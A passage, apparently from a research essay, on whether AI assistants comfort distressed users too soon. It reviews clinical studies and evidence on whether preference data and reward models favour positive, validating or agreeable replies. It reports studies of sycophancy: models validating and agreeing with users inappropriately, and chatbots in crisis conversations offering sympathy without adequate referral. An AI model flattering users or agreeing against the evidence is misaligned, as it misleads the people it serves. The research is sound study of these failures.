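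Reframing can meet a similar reception among people with low self-esteem. *You Can't Always Give What You Want* (Denise Marigold and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of supporting someone after a bad experience. Positive reframing involved, for example, pointing out what the person could learn from it or how things might improve, while validation acknowledged the negative feeling. Across imagined scenarios and real interactions, people with low self-esteem were less receptive to reframing than people with high self-esteem, but both groups received validation about equally well. This may be partly because people want others to see them as they see themselves, and a cheerful account of a failure suggests that the listener doesn't.

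This is one of the easier findings to apply to assistants, because the support came from ordinary people in brief exchanges and required no clinical skill. However, the research measured whether people welcomed the support, and unwelcome advice can still be good. The finding also suggests one reason why raters might disagree about a hopeful reply, which a single reward score would hide. Low self-esteem may well be more common among distressed users than among raters, though that is a guess.

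### Reassurance that has to be repeated

In health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), comfort brings brief relief, which leads people to seek it again. Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick make this argument in *Morbid Preoccupations, Health Anxiety and Reassurance* (1986). A man with health anxiety, for example, notices a headache and fears a brain tumour. He asks his doctor, who says it's nothing, and his fear drops. That relief rewards asking, just as relief from a fear of germs rewards handwashing. Soon he wonders whether he described the headache properly, or whether the doctor was listening, and he asks again. Because he always asks, he never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer.

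Salkovskis and Warwick supported this account with evidence from only two patients, but it has shaped treatment. Therapists for OCD commonly agree with the patient, and often with the family, to stop giving reassurance while the patient practises tolerating the doubt. Such treatment has done well in trials, but the trials tested it as a whole, so they can't show how much stopping reassurance contributed.

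Of all the clinical arguments, this one probably carries over to assistants most directly, because the cycle needs only a source of answers. A doctor is available every few weeks and a spouse eventually loses patience, but an assistant will answer the same question for the fortieth time at three in the morning, and the user can open a new chat if the old one becomes awkward. The user Anderson and colleagues imagined, who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is just busy, is in a milder version of the same cycle.

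There are two complications. First, reassurance is often correct and useful. Someone who asks once whether a twitching eyelid means a brain tumour should be told that it almost certainly doesn't. Repeated asking is the only sign of a problem, and an assistant without memory of past chats can't detect it. Second, a therapist would want the person to stay with the uncertainty rather than explore the worry, and that may mean a shorter conversation. If the assistant asks patient questions about a headache and what it might mean, the user gets a long conversation about brain tumours, which could serve as one more form of checking.

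### Whether fear must fall before the session ends

Exposure therapy is the most directly relevant to endings. The therapist helps someone face what they fear, such as spiders or a racing heart, without escaping. Anxiety rises during the exercise, and clinicians regard this as a necessary part of learning that the danger is not what it seemed. People accept the anxiety for the sake of this learning, and *No pain, no gain revisited* (Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald, 2024) points out that a treatment that worked as well without it would be preferable.

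For a long time, therapists tried to continue exposure exercises until the patient's fear subsided. Edna Foa and Michael Kozak's influential theory of emotional processing treated a fall in fear during the session as one sign that the treatment was working. On that view, a session should end with the patient calmer, and stopping early might do harm.

In *Maximizing Exposure Therapy*, Michelle Craske and colleagues (2014) concluded from earlier studies that how far fear drops by the end of a session is a poor guide to how afraid the person will be at follow-up. They explain this by inhibitory learning, in which exposure adds a new association that competes with the old one without erasing it. For example, someone who associates a racing heart with collapse also learns to associate it with not collapsing. The new association grows stronger when events contradict what the person expected, whether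 or not they feel calm at the time.

A therapist might ask a patient who is convinced they'll faint if their heart beats fast to run on the spot for several minutes. If the patient doesn't faint, they may finish the session still frightened but having learned what they needed to. Another patient might do the same exercise while gripping a chair and end up calm, but believing that the chair saved them. Craske and colleagues therefore recommend choosing exercises by what the patient expects to happen and phasing out props like the chair. Reassurance from the therapist can also be a prop.

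If this holds for conversations with assistants, how calm a user feels at the end is a poor guide to whether the conversation was good. That doesn't make calm harmful, and the theory gives no reason to send people away upset. The theory also concerns fears that an event can disprove, so it doesn't cover someone grieving for their father, whose loss has already happened. And exposure patients agree in advance to be frightened. A person who opens a chat late at night to calm down hasn't, and if they leave feeling worse, they may not come back to work out what they learned.

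### When a feeling is too much to bear

All these approaches assume that the person can stand the feeling for a while, a capacity clinicians call affect tolerance. Schechter, Ronningstam and colleagues (2019), in *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients*, describe it roughly as the ability to think while feeling strong emotions, and to bear them without suppressing them, dissociating (mentally detaching from the experience) or acting on impulse. One aim of their treatment is to increase this capacity. A therapist who always soothed the patient at once would give them little practice at bearing strong emotions.

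The psychiatrist Daniel Siegel introduced a related idea, the window of tolerance, which is the range of arousal within which a person can feel something and still reflect on it. Above the window they are panicking or enraged, and below it they are numb or shut down. Someone outside the window needs help getting back in before they can explore a painful subject. The window is more a teaching image than a measurement, and there is no agreed way to find its edges. It is still useful because it explains why a therapist who believes in staying with feelings might spend the first ten minutes of a session calming someone down.

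Schechter and colleagues write that in unbearable states, thinking becomes rigid and concrete, the sense of time narrows to the present, and people stop seeing alternatives. Asking someone in that state to explore their despair would be dangerous, and the first task is to assess how safe they are. The therapist also offers hope from early on. But quick relief can be risky too, because a patient may feel better as soon as they enter hospital and then collapse when they go home to the same pressures. Schechter and colleagues think this is probably a major reason why suicide is so common soon after discharge. They base their approach on long clinical experience and a selective reading of the literature, and they haven't tested it in a trial.

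*Emotion in Psychotherapy*, a research review by Greenberg and Pascual-Leone, distinguishes becoming aware of and aroused by an emotion from regulating it, reflecting on it and transforming it. The review holds that which of these helps depends on the client's problem. The study *Factors influencing quality of processing in EMDR therapy* notes a related controversy among trauma therapists over whether people with complex early trauma or poorly regulated emotions need a preparation phase before EMDR, a treatment in which patients recall traumatic memories while following a moving stimulus.

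Verkooyen and colleagues tested whether painful therapy sessions tend to be good ones, using a sample of 80 outpatients in Maastricht with mild to moderate problems. After four sessions, 69% reported at least one negative experience that they attributed at least partly to the therapy. The most common was feeling overwhelmed by emotions, at 35%. People with more negative experiences had slightly worse symptoms at the end of treatment (a correlation of 0.25), but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for initial symptoms, whether patients had a partner, and their positive experiences. Positive experiences, most often of feeling accepted and understood by the therapist, predicted improvement. Of the 130 people who agreed to take part, 47 didn't complete all the questionnaires, and those who found therapy most painful may be among them.

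That counts against the idea that pain itself helps. It is consistent with Pascual-Leone and Greenberg's study, where clients in the unproductive episodes were also distressed. The difference was whether the distress turned into something more definite. Neither study supports an assistant merely keeping people upset for longer.

In *Experiences of Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder With Imagery Rescripting*, Schaich, Braakmann and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 patients about a technique in which they relive a distressing childhood memory. Once the feelings are strong, the therapist or another helper enters the imagined scene and changes it so that the child gets what they needed. The technique aims for a better ending, but only after the patient has felt the distress of the original memory. Many patients described exhaustion at first, and 16 of the 21 said the technique had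 stabilised them. There was no comparison group, so other parts of their therapy may have contributed.

Four patients said the therapist had sometimes gone too fast. One recalled, "I wasn't actually ready yet." Five felt left alone with their thoughts and emotions afterwards, and patients valued having enough time at the end to talk about the experience. An AI assistant has to judge readiness from text alone, and "I feel nothing" might come from someone who has shut down or from someone who is all right. If it draws out a painful memory, it can't reserve the last ten minutes for recovery because the user may close the app at any point, and there is usually no next appointment.

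## Clinical reasons for bringing relief

Many clinicians would say that a distressed person benefits from leaving a conversation calmer or with a plan for the next day. Cognitive behavioural therapy, one of the best-tested treatments for depression and anxiety, largely consists of helping people question upsetting interpretations and change what they do. A conversation that stays with a feeling can turn into co-rumination if the person's view of the situation never changes. Someone who has to speak at a funeral tomorrow may need help with the speech first.

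### Comfort and reframing after an upsetting film

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reports the best experiment on this side. In it, 89 people watched nine and a half minutes of footage about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each viewer then talked about it for five to ten minutes with someone close to them, usually a friend. Following written instructions, some listeners responded with empathy and others stayed emotionally neutral. About half of each group also reframed the film, for example by pointing out that the footage had helped bring about tougher laws on sex tourism, and that people also develop vaccines and fight poverty. The rest offered no opinion.

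Viewers rated how upset they were from 1 to 10 after the conversation and again two days later, right after watching the film a second time.

| Listener | After the conversation | Two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic, reframed the film | 6.50 | 6.09 |
| Empathic, no reframing | 7.55 | 7.15 |
| Neutral, reframed the film | 5.82 | 5.30 |
| Neutral, no reframing | 6.65 | 7.02 |

Reframing reduced distress on both days. Empathy slightly increased distress at first and made no reliable difference later, but viewers with an empathic listener felt closer to that person and less lonely right afterwards. Two days later, they also rated the conversation as more beneficial (4.51 out of 7, against 3.96). That difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that people preferred comfort is weaker than the evidence that reframing worked.

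Nils and Rimé's explanation for the result is that describing something upsetting brings back the original interpretation, and with it the original feeling, unless the interpretation changes. Comfort can ease the distress for some hours, but then the feeling returns along with the wish to talk again, a little like the cycle of repeated reassurance in health anxiety. They cite an earlier film experiment with a similar result. Viewers whose listener challenged their perspective recovered better than those who hadn't talked at all, but viewers whose listener was supportive did not.

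This complicates the worry about preference training. If raters resemble these viewers, they will tend to prefer empathic replies, whether or not those replies reframe anything. Training would then produce an assistant that listens warmly and leaves people about as upset as before, which is nearly the opposite of one that hurries them toward relief.

But the listeners' instructions here included questions about what the film contained, which part was most shocking and whether it had changed the viewer's idea of human nature, so the reframing was hardly premature. Listeners who reframed also had to say that the viewer's emotions were normal and legitimate. They knew what had caused the distress and had some good news about it. An assistant replying to the first message about the father has no such news and doesn't yet know what hurts. It could easily produce a fluent reframe anyway. *AI Helps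 Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) reports that people judged ChatGPT-4's reframes better than about 80% of those written by humans.

### What helps people who call crisis lines

Crisis lines resemble distress conversations with an assistant more closely than therapy does. The caller usually talks to a stranger, often only once, and sometimes by text. Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US helplines. In the 1,431 crisis calls they analysed, improvement by the end of the call was associated with empathy, respect and collaborative problem-solving, which means finding out about the person's situation and working with them toward a plan. Active listening, which mostly involves reflecting back what the caller says, was not related to better outcomes. An earlier study by Mishara and Marc Daigle suggested the opposite, so the case against listening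 alone isn't settled.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had called the US Lifeline while suicidal, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. Callers rated their counsellors on engagement (which included listening and exploring feelings), collaborative problem-solving and attention to safety. Those who gave higher ratings on any of these were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call.

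None of this shows that problem-solving caused the improvement. Counsellors may find it easier to make plans with callers who are already recovering, and callers who feel better may remember their counsellor more kindly. Gould and colleagues had no comparison group and excluded callers who had needed emergency services. Even so, the results fit an approach that combines listening with practical help much better than one that treats practical help as an interruption.

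How a crisis call ends also seems to matter more than how an exposure session ends. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould et al., 2007) followed suicidal callers for up to three weeks and found that their intent to die at the end of the call was the best independent predictor of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts during that time. This is a reason to care about the state someone is in when a conversation ends, but it doesn't justify rewarding an assistant for the person's final mood, because someone can sound more cheerful and still intend to die.

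Relief can also last. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), callers who were in crisis but not suicidal became less distressed and less hopeless during the call, and continued to improve on both over the next few weeks. Researchers reached only half of the 1,617 callers for follow-up, and many people in a crisis would have improved without calling.

### When exploring feelings did not help

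Psychological debriefing became popular in the 1980s and 1990s as a way to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). According to *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, it was typically a single session held within hours or days of a traumatic event. Practitioners offered it to people who had been exposed to the event, without first checking who was struggling. Participants described what had happened, heard that their reactions were understandable, and learned about the effects of trauma.

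Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed the randomised trials and found no evidence that a single individual session of debriefing prevented PTSD or reduced depression or anxiety. Between 6 and 13 months after the trauma, people who had received debriefing had slightly worse PTSD symptoms than those who hadn't, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the margin of error only just excluded zero. The review concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease." *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* describes an earlier version of the review, in which 2 of 11 trials found harm and 6 found no effect. The trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find harm, so a survey at the end of the session might have missed the harm.

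The guideline *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* offers one explanation for why talking could make things worse. Most people recover from trauma without treatment, and repeatedly going over the event may interfere with that recovery. The results are less negative for people whose work exposed them to trauma. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* found four controlled studies in which debriefing helped and one in which it did harm, but no consistent benefit overall.

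This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an assistant should always draw out more feeling. A chat with an assistant resembles debriefing in that it may be the only session, and nobody has assessed the person or will check on them next week. But the user chose to start the chat and can change the subject. Debriefing also hurried people, since it aimed to get them through their emotions quickly, on a schedule that suited the organisers. The trials therefore count against pressing people to talk, but provide little evidence about listening to someone who has brought up the subject themselves. Asking the bereaved user one gentle question about the numbness seems safe enough, but pressing for details of the father's last hours because the user *ought* to be feeling something would be much closer to the debriefing that failed.

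### Whether the right order settles the argument

If exploration and practical help are both useful, perhaps they only need to come in the right order. The communication researcher Bo Feng has proposed that someone giving advice should first comfort the person, then ask about the problem and analyse it with them, and only then advise. In Feng's experiments, people who read conversations rated the advice more highly when it came after the first two steps.

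Andrew High and James Dillard (2012) combined studies of "person-centred" comforting messages, which acknowledge someone's feelings and, at their best, help the person explain and explore them. Messages that did this more fully were associated with better results. This kind of comfort leaves room to keep talking about a problem, and may be the easiest way to start. However, in many studies in this field, people judge messages about imagined problems, so the results can't show how someone in real distress will feel a week later.

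Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, coded what counsellors did at each turn of 269 real online chats with suicidal adults. They classed 202 chats as resolved, usually because the person had clearly become less suicidal or distressed, and 67 as unresolved. In both groups, counsellors began with roughly 85% listening and then moved toward problem-solving. In resolved chats this shift continued, and by the 50th turn about two-thirds of what counsellors did was problem-solving. In unresolved chats the shift was slower, levelled off, and finally reversed slightly. The overall share of listening differed by only four percentage points between the groups, so the difference was mainly in when counsellors listened.

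The researchers suggest that counsellors in unresolved chats may have moved to problem-solving too fast, noticed that the relationship was suffering, and gone back to listening. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The reversal began around the 60th turn, while unresolved chats averaged only 30 turns, so it is based on a few very long conversations. It may also partly reflect the type of curve the researchers fitted, which has to bend back eventually. People who were calming down may have allowed the counsellor to move on, while those who weren't kept bringing the conversation back to their pain. The coding scheme also counted approval and reassurance as active listening, so the study can't distinguish a counsellor who listened at the start from one who opened with quick reassurance.

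Nils and Rimé similarly suggest that comfort may suit people best soon after an upsetting event, when most aren't ready to see it differently, and that reframing may work better later. But their experiment doesn't support treating this order as a strict rule. Viewers accepted a new perspective within minutes of watching a disturbing film, and the least upset group had listeners who reframed the film without showing any empathy. If reframing worked only after comfort, that group should have done badly. However, a film is much easier to get over than a death, and with about 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from combining comfort and reframing.

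Much of the disagreement about ordinary distress probably goes away if listening comes before relief. The importance of this order would explain why Eve, the grieving client, rejected interpretations she thought were true, and why crisis counsellors can be practical without seeming cold. But listening first doesn't solve the problem of someone who repeatedly seeks reassurance, because it doesn't make a fortieth answer any better. It also doesn't justify debriefing, which gave people plenty of opportunity to talk but at a time they hadn't chosen.

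Assistants can also fit the whole sequence into one message. A message that offered sympathy, then an explanation, then a list of coping steps would follow Feng's order but give the user no chance to speak in between. A developer applying this research would need to check whether the user had answered a question before the advice arrived, not just whether sympathy came first.

### When someone's life is in danger

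Someone who writes that they have just taken an overdose needs emergency help at once. Exploring their feelings first would delay that help, so an assistant should steer the conversation firmly toward getting it, even if the person would rather talk about something else. When the danger is less immediate, the assistant has more time to listen, but it still needs to find out how serious the danger is and connect the person with people who can help.

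US crisis centres used to differ widely in how they handled calls from people at imminent risk of suicide. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that centres in one study sent emergency services in only 37.9% of cases where callers had done something to kill themselves just before ringing. In 2012 the Lifeline adopted a policy for callers at imminent risk. According to training slides from Crisis Now (2022), the policy put active engagement with the caller first and included a warning about the risks of "rescue" without consent. It listed empathy, offers to call back, reframing and action plans among the most effective things a counsellor can do. Counsellors can steer and listen together. In the chats Cox and colleagues studied, one counsellor asked, "What about flushing the pills?", which moves the person toward safety and still leaves them to answer.

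*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October 2026, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI published the same month, found the same pattern. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should do. A panel of three language models then judged the replies of 25 models against those lists.

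In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step for getting help. But when Rein and colleagues reviewed 200 of these cases, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service in the final reply or earlier. The problem was usually that the guidance was incomplete or too generic. Models fell further short on de-escalation, which means reducing the immediate danger or agitation. The median model met only 46% of the criteria for de-escalation, compared with about 85% for compassion. On this evidence, assistants in a crisis often offer sympathy with too little active help, which fits poorly with the charge that they intervene too much.

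The results also suggest one way training could make this worse. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had missed a criterion, next to a reply that met it, and asked which was better to send. The models chose the reply that met the criterion only 10.4% of the time, or 34.0% when another model had written it. Developers often use models as raters, so this preference could influence preference training. But the experiment didn't train any models, and the models also tended to favour their own writing.

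### When a referral ends the conversation

Giving someone a crisis line number can save their life, but it can also be a polite way to stop listening, depending largely on the rest of the reply. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes a minimum standard that four licensed clinicians drew up for an assistant's reply to someone in crisis. The assistant should acknowledge the risk, show concern, encourage the person to seek help, give specific resources and invite them to continue the conversation. This invitation keeps the referral from ending the conversation.

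A referral may not do much by itself. About half the callers Gould and colleagues interviewed had received a referral for mental health services, but having one was unrelated to whether they found the call helpful, whether the call had stopped them from killing themselves, or whether suicidal thoughts had returned. All of them had already talked with a trained counsellor, though, so a referral may have added little. It could matter much more to someone who confides only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who disclosed her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. An assistant that listened patiently to such a person but never referred her to anyone else would be failing her.

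A referral is most likely to end the conversation when the assistant gives it instead of an answer, or before asking whether the person is in danger. Replying to "some days I don't see the point" with only a phone number can suggest that the subject is closed. If the assistant first asks whether the person is thinking about suicide, then gives the number and offers to help them decide what to say when they call, the person has a next step and the conversation can continue until they have taken it.

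Benchmarks can encourage the wrong way of bringing relief. Rein and colleagues scored only the final reply in each conversation, so an assistant that gave a crisis number early could lose marks for not repeating it. This had happened in about a fifth of the longer conversations they examined. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and the top model's typical reply was 747 words, a lot for someone in crisis to read. Clinicians would presumably spread much of that over several turns.

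The user whose father died hasn't mentioned suicide, and "I feel nothing" isn't enough to justify answering with a hotline and little else, though it might still be a sign of something serious. If later messages suggest hopelessness, the assistant should ask directly about thoughts of suicide, even if that interrupts a conversation about grief that is going well.

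## What preference data and reward models favour

Preference training can teach an assistant to hurry distressed people toward feeling better only if raters' choices, or the reward models fitted to those choices, favour replies that do so. Researchers have searched several large collections of choices for related preferences for positive wording, validation and agreement, but none of them studied conversations with distressed people separately. The closest anyone has come is studying 1,404 requests for personal advice.

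### Positive wording

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found that replies with high ratings tend to sound more positive. They analysed two public datasets with VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds, mainly from a list of words with scores attached. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and rated the replies on a scale up to 100. In UltraFeedback, a language model rated the replies on a scale up to 10, so that dataset shows what an automated rater favours. The highly rated replies were more positive in both datasets, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

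But Bian and colleagues counted every reply above the midpoint of the scale as preferred and every reply below it as dispreferred, rather than comparing replies to the same message. This put 97,108 of PRISM's 136,742 replies in the preferred group. That group may contain a higher proportion of replies to pleasant questions. PRISM's organisers asked some participants to talk about controversial subjects, and a reply about a war will contain grim words however good it is. The replies also came from 21 models. If the better models wrote more cheerfully, positive wording would go with high ratings even if nobody cared about it.

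A word list is also a poor way to measure sentiment in conversations about grief. VADER probably counts two words in "I'm sorry for your loss" as negative, though most people would call the sentence comforting.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found almost no correlation between a reply's sentiment and whether raters preferred it. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose between two replies. The correlation was about 0.017. With equal numbers of chosen and rejected replies, that means the chosen ones were more positive by about 0.03 standard deviations, a difference too small to notice when reading. The correlation between politeness and preference was −0.007.

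These results may not contradict each other, since both are compatible with a real but tiny preference for positive wording. Bian and colleagues emphasise that their difference was statistically significant, but almost any difference is significant in datasets of this size. If Oprea and Bâra used all 160,800 training pairs, even their correlation of 0.017 would be more than nine standard errors from zero.

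Another possible reason for the gap is that Oprea and Bâra may have measured too much text. They report an average length of 956 characters for chosen "responses" and 940 for rejected ones, with a maximum of 10,991 for both. The individual replies they print are far shorter, so they seem to have measured whole conversations, which are identical in each pair up to the last reply. If they scored sentiment on whole conversations too, the shared text would have hidden most of any difference between the final replies.

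Some users in HH-RLHF ask for things they shouldn't have, and a cheerful answer to them can be the worse one. In one conversation, a user says they feel much better when they get drunk. In one reply, the assistant begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and asks how the user feels when they don't drink. The rater chose the other reply, in which the assistant observes that the user seems to drink to calm down when stressed and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness.

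That is about as close to a distress conversation as the published examples get, and the reply with coping advice was chosen over the one with a question. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the reply with the question also offered congratulations on heavy drinking. Oprea and Bâra estimated how much each word contributed to a reward model's score for the chosen reply, and found that "mindfulness" and "breaths" raised the score while "emotions" lowered it slightly.

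### Cheerfulness in simulated group chats

Bian and colleagues also compared eight models by having them hold 4,400 group chats, in which each participant had an invented identity and wrote two or three sentences per turn. One topic was how people would adapt if all technology stopped working for a week. The models generally sounded more positive than people in two datasets of human chats. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six, and o3 did not differ reliably from one human dataset.

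Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning through a problem may interrupt a model's tendency to please people. That's possible, but the eight models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made the difference. It also included nobody who was upset or wanted help, only models replying to other models' pleasant remarks. In tests with one small model, the chats became more cheerful as groups grew beyond five. A reasoning model that sounds neutral about a world without technology might still console a bereaved user in the first sentence of its reply.

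### Validation and agreement

Positive wording is only loosely related to comfort, so it helps to look at studies that classified what replies do. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced a set of measures called ELEPHANT for this purpose. They searched three preference datasets for personal advice queries and found 1,404, of which 946 came from PRISM. A language model then labelled the preferred and dispreferred replies for four behaviours:

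- Emotional validation, defined as language that reassures the user and offers empathy without criticism.
- Indirect language, such as hedging and presenting advice as a suggestion.
- Indirect action, meaning advice limited to coping or thinking differently, which leaves the user's situation as it was.
- Accepting the user's framing, even when its assumptions are doubtful.

Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. Cheng and colleagues found no difference in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

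This fits somewhat better with the idea that raters reward comfort than with the idea that they reward agreement. If raters mainly wanted agreement, they would probably favour replies that accept the user's version of events. But they may rarely have had a choice between a reply that did and one that didn't. In a separate test, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies on average, and raters can't show a preference on this when both replies in a pair accept it.

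The breathing exercises and the letter to the dead in the example about the father would probably count as indirect action, and raters showed no detectable preference for advice of that kind. The measure compares coping advice with more forceful advice, such as telling someone to leave a partner, and not with waiting, so this result isn't evidence about timing.

The definition of emotional validation also doesn't separate acknowledging a feeling from offering reassurance, a distinction this question depends on. "It makes sense that you feel numb" and "you'll be all right" would both qualify, but only the second is early reassurance. A rater who liked the first and disliked the second could produce the same result as one who liked both.

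A later version of the ELEPHANT study covers four datasets, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences reported there as small. Yet models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies to open-ended advice questions, compared with 22% for people. Either training greatly magnifies a small preference, or much of the validation comes from somewhere else. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) addresses this question by scoring models with ELEPHANT at successive stages of training.

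Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, labelled replies in HH-RLHF for various features and found that raters tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later distinguished between warranted and unwarranted agreement, which the earlier work had not done. Agreeing with someone who says the earth orbits the sun, for example, is warranted.

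The study used three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the messages themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website vote between two models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries picked one of four replies. A language model graded each reply on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating the user's message. The last column below leaves out ties.

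| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | How often the more agreeable reply won when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and the average preference for agreement was modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. That seems right about the raters, but the results are less reassuring about the effect of training on their choices, because the measured preferences fall on either side of the hypothetical 55% preference for hope used in the earlier calculation.

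The same calculation, again with an even split at the start and β at 0.1, shows how much the difference between datasets could matter. With HH-RLHF's figures, the score gap is ln(35.5 / 24.9), or about 0.35, and the trained model would give the agreeable reply about 97% of the time. With Community Alignment's figures, the gap is about 0.10 and the share is 73%. Real replies differ in many other ways, and the agreeable reply often wins because it's also correct, so these figures illustrate how sensitive the outcome is and aren't forecasts.

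The averages also hide large differences between kinds of claim. When the user made a false or unsupportable claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment participants favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The people, the messages they saw and the instructions they followed all differed, so it's hard to know which difference caused the gap.

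### The cases nearest to distress

Some of these messages resemble a distress conversation more than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled a claim unverifiable if it concerned the user's own experience, as in "My boss yelled at me today". They labelled users as having low openness to disagreement if they seemed defensive or emotionally charged, or wanted validation. Where both labels applied, the preference for the more agreeable reply was 17.2 points in Chatbot Arena, 5.6 in HH-RLHF and −1.4 in Community Alignment.

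There is some evidence that people favour agreement when a user is upset about something only that user can know. But the direction of this preference differs across the three datasets, and the category is broad, including both grieving people and angry people who want someone to take their side.

When users made unverifiable claims about themselves, agreeableness made almost no difference to which reply US participants in Community Alignment preferred (0.3 points over 1,176 comparisons). When the claims were contested, meaning there was real evidence on both sides, participants favoured the *less* agreeable reply by 14.2 points, though over only 267 comparisons.

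A preference for responses that disagree with the user could be a preference for comfort, because the consoling reply to someone who writes "I was a terrible son" is to contradict them. But the same category includes people with an inflated view of themselves, who don't welcome disagreement, and the figures don't separate the two groups. A dataset could therefore show no preference for agreement, or even a preference against it, and still teach a model to reassure people who are hard on themselves.

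The scale places clarifying questions third-lowest of its seven steps, below neutral replies and well below validation. Asking the bereaved user "What is the nothing like?" would probably rank there, while telling them that numbness is how the mind protects itself would score higher. The scale's designers probably didn't intend this effect, but it means that a preference for agreeable replies is partly a preference for other kinds of reply over questions. The size of that part is unclear because the reported gaps combine every possible pair of steps on the scale.

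The grading adds some noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade which reply in each pair was more agreeable, or whether the two were tied, and any two models agreed in only 54% to 61% of cases. All three models' grades showed a positive average preference in every dataset, so the overall direction is fairly secure. I'm more cautious about the smaller categories.

### When a model does the rating

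Developers who replace human raters with models have to tell the models what to look for, and the wording can introduce new preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write instructions for grading replies on 20 desirable-sounding values, including empathy and supportiveness. The request didn't mention agreement, but the instructions for supportiveness were to reward replies that "validate their views" and mark down those that "challenge the user's position".

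They then trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a judge following each set of instructions, and others on scores from a judge following instructions for the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, and the second in 36.9%. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at about 6 percentage points.

This effect is small, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. Still, the researchers changed the reward and then observed the trained model, which they couldn't have done by studying existing preference data. A developer could plausibly make the same mistake with comfort. For instance, they might ask for empathy and get instructions that reward replies for making the user feel better. The model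 could then learn to hurry comfort even if nobody had preferred it.

### How reward models score single words

A reward model has to generalise from a limited number of choices, so it may not share a preference found in its training data. Studying the model directly avoids having to guess. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens per model.

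Positive words scored higher than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, moving from a mildly positive word to a very positive one changed the score more than an equal move among negative words. Training a model on such scores would therefore reward making a pleasant answer more pleasant more than it would reward making a bleak answer less bleak.

The question limits what this can tell us about distress, because it asks for something wonderful and "love" scores well partly for being a good answer. When Christian and colleagues asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the slope became steeper on the negative side, although only five of the ten models showed this. Reward models' scores seem to depend on whether a word suits the question, not just on how cheerful it is.

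If the same holds for longer text, a reward model might favour a sombre reply to a sombre message, which would count against the idea that reward models push every conversation towards hope. But someone who writes about their father's death isn't asking for a sad word or a happy one. A condolence and a hopeful remark would both be suitable replies, and one-word answers can't show which would score higher.

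The models' rankings also differed. One ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while another from the same developer gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity". Christian and colleagues trace part of such variation to the language models the reward models were built from. This makes it risky to generalise from public reward models to the private ones companies use for their assistants.

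Most of the reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones, even after adjusting for positive words being more common. The adjusted effect was weak for one of the positive questions. The researchers didn't test whether the pattern holds for whole phrases, but if it does, reward models would score stock consolations slightly higher than less familiar wording.

### Length, brevity and the first sentence

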